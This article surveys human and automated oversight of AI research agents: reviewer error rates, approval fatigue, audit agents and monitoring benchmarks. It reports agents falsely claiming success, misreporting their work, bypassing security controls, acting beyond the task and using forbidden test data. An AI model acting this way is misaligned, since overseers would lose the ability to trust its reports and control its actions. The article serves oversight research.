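Output alone was a poor guide to the cause of an error because different faults can produce the same output. If a simulation of flow past a cylinder gives a vortex-shedding frequency that is too low, the cause could be the mesh, the time step or the inflow speed. An engineer who sees only the plot can tell the agent that the result is wrong but not what to fix.

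In that case, the output at least looks wrong. Ding and colleagues also cite independent evaluations of end-to-end research agents, including Sakana AI's, in which polished papers hid failures that were visible in the code and workflow records. The agent's own account may not help reviewers find such failures. In one experiment they cite, an agent working from a prompt alone claimed success on all eight of its tasks, but checks confirmed none of them. The agent's claims matched the results only when the system's design forced each claim through a verification step.

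### Measuring the reviewer

Almost every system in the survey includes a human checkpoint, for example before a laboratory experiment or before new code goes into use. Ding and colleagues object that developers often present these checkpoints as safeguards without specifying what the reviewer verifies, what they can see or how often they are right. They argue that human review, like any other check, has an error rate that somebody has to measure.

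One ranking of checks has eight levels, based on whether passing the check guarantees that a claim is true and how hard the check is to fool. Formal proof checkers are at the top, followed by executable tests and physical experiments. Expert judgement is on the sixth level, and a model judging its own output is on the eighth.

The ranking applies to individual claims, and one project can contain several kinds. A test can pass while the study answers the wrong question, and a proof checker can confirm a proof but not that the formal statement means what the mathematician intended. An expert may be the best check available on whether a study or formal statement matches what was intended, which makes the expert's error rate more important.

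A log of approvals doesn't reveal that rate. Suppose an agent submits 100 results, ten of them wrong, to three different reviewers:

| Reviewer | Wrong results caught | Right results rejected | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 0 of 10 | 0 of 90 | 90% |
| Careful | 8 of 10 | 5 of 90 | 93% |
| Suspicious | 9 of 10 | 40 of 90 | 59% |

The share of correct decisions is almost the same for the careful reviewer and the one who approves everything, so a laboratory needs the measures in the first two columns. To calculate those, it has to know which results are wrong, and it can do this by planting some known errors among them. According to Ding and colleagues, developers of research agents rarely measure this.

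### Deference, fatigue and short lists

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. In a large behavioural experiment by Naito and Shirado, described in the survey, people who treated an AI system as a predictive authority restricted their own choices and gave up guaranteed rewards, even when the predictions failed. Ding and colleagues infer that a scientist may likewise accept an agent's framing of a problem instead of testing it. That is plausible, but the participants were making choices about rewards, not reviewing research.

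People can also trust a machine too little. Another experiment in the survey found that participants who overestimated their own ability relied too little on good advice. Telling reviewers more about the machine doesn't reliably fix either problem. In one study, people debugged a model to expose its weaknesses, and then relied on it less overall instead of more selectively.

Restricting people's choices can help when the restriction is well designed. In a large study by Straitouri and colleagues, also in the survey, an AI system narrowed the actions a person could choose from, and the two together did better than either alone.

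The benefit of a short list depends on how often it includes the best option. Suppose a scientist picks the best of many possible experiments 60% of the time, and picks it from a short list 80% of the time when the list includes it. If the list includes it 95% of the time, the scientist chooses it in 76% of cases. If the list includes it only 70% of the time, the figure falls to 56%, and the scientist would do better without the list. The system in the study calibrated its list, but an agent that offers its top three hypotheses usually gives no assurance about how often they include the best one, so the scientist should be free to reject all three.

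Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes from approving one request after another. Part of the problem is limited time. A reviewer with an hour can spend 15 minutes on each of four requests but only 90 seconds on each of 40, which is too little time to check unfamiliar code.

There is little direct evidence on when human review catches an agent's errors. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a study of four software engineers who became less engaged as a task went on and missed details in the assistant's output. It also cites interviews with 17 developers who described their oversight as spot-checking and rules of thumb, not full review. Experienced Claude Code users are more willing than newer users to skip step-by-step approval, which could reflect fatigue or well-founded trust.

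### What users have to watch for

A reviewer also needs to know which failures to expect. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, collected 163,487 posts from eight communities on Reddit, some centred on coding tools and others on AI agents more broadly. A language model picked out 4,367 posts in which an agent had departed from what its user expected, and sorted the 6,623 separate incidents into 23 kinds. The most common were:

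| What the agent did | Share of incidents |
|---|---|
| Kept running without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignored an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departed from the expected course or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Misreported what it had done | 10.3% |
| Used far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Did work outside the task | 7.5% |

These shares are based on complaints, so they leave out failures that users didn't notice. To cover those too, the researchers showed short scenarios to 73 experienced users, who rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Users tended to rate the more serious kinds of failure as less easy to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). The failures rated both serious and hard to notice included bypassing security controls, taking a consequential step without asking, and falsely claiming to have done something.

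Users also failed to recall some kinds of failure until they were prompted. When the researchers asked for an example before showing any scenarios, only 36 of the 73 users described a specific failure, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Once shown the scenarios, users recognised all 23 from experience. A laboratory's review checklist will therefore probably be incomplete if it is based on what scientists remember going wrong.

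These are ratings of written scenarios, so they don't measure how many errors people catch in real work. Users who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than did users who only thought it plausible. Experience may teach people what to look for, but someone who never noticed a failure would not report having experienced it, so the difference could also come from who ended up in each group.

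### Displays that raise confidence

Most agents keep a record of their steps, but reading it may not be enough to catch their errors. In three user studies, *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that people missed errors when the display listed and summarised the agent's steps, and that long records overwhelmed them. The researchers also tried a display that organised the record around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. According to *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, this display improved people's confidence more than their accuracy.

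A reviewer who feels surer without being much more accurate may stop checking sooner. The new display also depends on software to identify the agent's assumptions, and agents often give no sign of noticing that they have made any. Many participants had avoided using the display by doing the task themselves in a browser, which isn't an option when the task is a week of simulations.

Links to evidence can mislead as well. *HANSEL* (2026), a paper on checking the work of web agents, points out that when an agent has sorted a page by price and filtered it by location, a user who follows the link may see the page without either setting. The user then has to reconstruct the search before checking the answer. A scientist has the same problem with a plot that doesn't show which runs the agent excluded. The paper also cites evidence that extra explanations can take up users' time without making their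 decisions more accurate.

Mittal and colleagues recommend previewing consequential work in a dry run, grouping the agent's actions by goal, and backing its final report with evidence that the system records independently, such as screenshots. They haven't tested these ideas. Another approach is to have a software monitor search the agent's record on the reviewer's behalf. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) introduces AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests whether a monitor can find consequential choices that the agent never mentioned to the user, along with the evidence for them.

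### A map of 103 papers

Human review gets harder when agents produce papers faster than people can read them. FARS, an autonomous research system started on 12 February 2026, produced more than 166 papers in a little over 417 hours, or about one every two and a half hours. *AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)* (Pal and Mueller, 2026) presents a set of linked charts for overseeing such output and applies it to FARS's first 103 papers.

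One chart places papers on similar topics close together and colours them by review score, so a scientist can see how the system's topics shift over time. A second shows which weaknesses reviewers tend to mention together, and a third plots each paper's novelty against its score. A scientist might start with the overall scores, look for recurring weaknesses, and then choose a few papers to read in full.

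About three quarters of the papers had middling scores between 5 and 6, so the scores alone give little help in choosing among them. Low-scoring papers were more likely to have weak baselines, missing related work and too little statistical testing. Pal and Mueller infer that rigour distinguishes better papers from worse ones more than novelty does. However, the scores and criticisms came from the same automated reviews, so we would expect some connection between them.

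The automated reviews are also the tool's main weakness in detecting errors. If the reviewer misses a fault in the code behind a polished paper, the paper will look fine on every chart. Pal and Mueller describe AIMC as a way to decide where experts should look, not to validate results. Their case study examines the papers' weaknesses, topics and quality, and which papers deserve a closer look, but it doesn't test whether scientists catch more errors with the charts than without them. A scientist who uses such a tool should probably also read a few highly rated papers chosen at random.

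### Asking an auditor instead of reading the logs

*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) instead has the scientist put questions to another agent. DiscoveryAgent works in rounds, testing one hypothesis on its own in each. Between rounds, the scientist can accept or edit one of the hypotheses it proposes for the next round, or write their own. DiscoveryAgent saves every query, result and version of the code.

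An audit agent can search all the research agent's records. A scientist might ask it why the research agent excluded some data, or which line of code produced a number. The normal version can only read the records, so it can't alter the research under review. A second version can rerun analyses, but only in a separate folder.

The team tested the auditor by taking 50 claims from one of DiscoveryAgent's final reports and falsifying 25 of them, for example by inflating a number or deleting a caveat. An auditor running on GPT-5.6 Sol achieved an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.965. When the auditor had the report but not the records, the score fell to 0.268.

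The second figure makes the contrast look larger than it is. An auditor that called all 50 claims false would have 100% recall and 50% precision, for an F1 of 0.67. The auditor without records scored lower because it could answer "uncertain", and the test counted only the claims it called outright false. Even so, 0.965 is far above 0.67, so the records clearly helped.

How a system organises its records also affected how well auditors did. They did worse on the records of two other systems, Kosmos and an ordinary coding agent. One falsified Kosmos claim raised a coverage figure from 44.3% to 58.7%, and only three of six auditors caught it, because the summary pointed to another file for the true value. In the coding agent's records, all three auditors missed the removal of a warning that the agent had chosen and evaluated its model on the same data. The records still contained evidence of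 this, scattered across several experiments.

### Eight reviewers and 36 planted errors

Queen and colleagues also tested whether the auditor helps people. Eight participants had up to an hour to review a paper with 36 planted errors. Four had the paper and the code, and the other four also had the research records and an audit agent:

| | Paper and code | With records and audit agent |
|---|---|---|
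| Problems reported per person | 5.25 | 8.25 |
| Reports that matched a planted error | 1 of 21 | 14 of 33 |
| Different planted errors found per person | 0.25 | 3.50 |

The paper's headline claim that scientists find 14 times as many valid errors with an audit agent comes from the last row. The exact ratio means little because each group had only four people and the first group had a single match. The first group was also told not to use any AI tools, so the study can't separate the benefit of this audit agent from that of an ordinary coding assistant. Even the assisted reviewers found an average of only 3.5 of the 36 errors within the hour, missing about 90% of them.

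A more convincing success came from an audit outside the planted-error tests. The team had told DiscoveryAgent not to use the test data for a protein-prediction task, but an audit agent traced some of DiscoveryAgent's predictions to a download of that data and identified the round when it happened. The team restored the project to the end of round 5, blocked the source and reran the later rounds. They could catch and undo the error because the download had left a record, someone asked the right question, and earlier versions of the project had been saved.

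In a genetics project, another error went unnoticed for longer. The agent treated genes as members of the same family because their names began with the same letters, such as "CD", which undermined the conclusion of round 3. A computational biologist was steering the project and could use an audit agent between rounds, but the mistake was found only in a later audit. Reviewers with access to the code can still miss this kind of error if they don't check how the agent defined a gene family.

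An astronomer who steered 16 rounds of another project reported that letting the system work on its own between rounds reduced approval fatigue. This is one person's impression, but it is plausible because a reviewer with fewer decisions to make can spend more time on each.

### When the auditor shares the agent's errors

In the test with falsified claims, Claude models inserted the errors and GPT models looked for them. Queen and colleagues deliberately used different model families. In ordinary use, however, they build their audit agents with Anthropic's software, and most of DiscoveryAgent itself runs on Claude. An auditor from the same model family may accept the agent's mistakes as reasonable.

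Agreement between two models is weaker evidence than it looks. Ding and colleagues point out that models share much of their training data, and that models acting as judges give higher scores to text that resembles what they would have written. One large audit of such judges found that they could be very consistent and still systematically wrong.

Suppose an auditor misses 20% of errors and a scientist misses 50%. If they miss errors independently, together they miss only 10%. If the scientist checks only what the auditor flags, together they miss at least 20%. And if the auditor makes the same mistake as the agent about, say, gene families, it could miss nearly every error of that kind.

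The test also measured only whether a report matched the records. If the agent makes a scientific mistake in the code and then accurately reports what it did, the report still matches. Queen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores don't measure scientific correctness. Tracing a failure to its origin seems much harder than checking a stated claim. Ding and colleagues cite work in which leading models identified the step where a multi-agent run went wrong only about 14% of the time.

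Scientists also have to be careful when they dispute an audit agent's findings. In one review session, the agent reported a numerical error, the participant pointed to a figure that supported the paper, and the agent withdrew the claim, apparently correctly. But models sometimes abandon correct answers when somebody confidently contradicts them, so a withdrawal alone is weak evidence that the paper is right. An executable test or a new measurement is better evidence because its errors are less likely to coincide with the model's.

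### Do reviewers lose the skill to review?

Human review catches an error only if the reviewer can recognise it. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) is an essay based on conversations with ten of the company's researchers and engineers. In it, Vivek Natarajan warns that a single invented claim on page 10 can invalidate an agent's entire output. According to the essay, catching such a claim may take a scientist with deep expertise. Scientists gain much of that expertise by doing the work that agents are taking over.

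The essay therefore suggests that science students may need periods of training without agents, just as mathematics students still prove theorems unaided. This worry is informed, but the essay offers no measurements of lost skill. Participants in Liu and colleagues' study of research proposals said they had thought less deeply, which gives the worry some support but doesn't show that they became less able to judge later proposals.

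Agents could also improve some of scientists' skills. The astronomer said that working with DiscoveryAgent had challenged prior assumptions about when images and brightness measurements complement each other. Seeing the results of 190 model configurations may teach a scientist things that building three by hand would not, but it is unclear whether it also teaches them to spot a bad configuration.

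Planted errors could help show whether working with agents every day weakens junior scientists' ability to catch mistakes. A laboratory could give junior scientists flawed analyses to review without an agent, then repeat the exercise with new analyses after six months. It could then compare those who had worked with agents every day with those who had spent part of the time working unaided. If the first group caught fewer errors, agent-free training would be worth the slower output.
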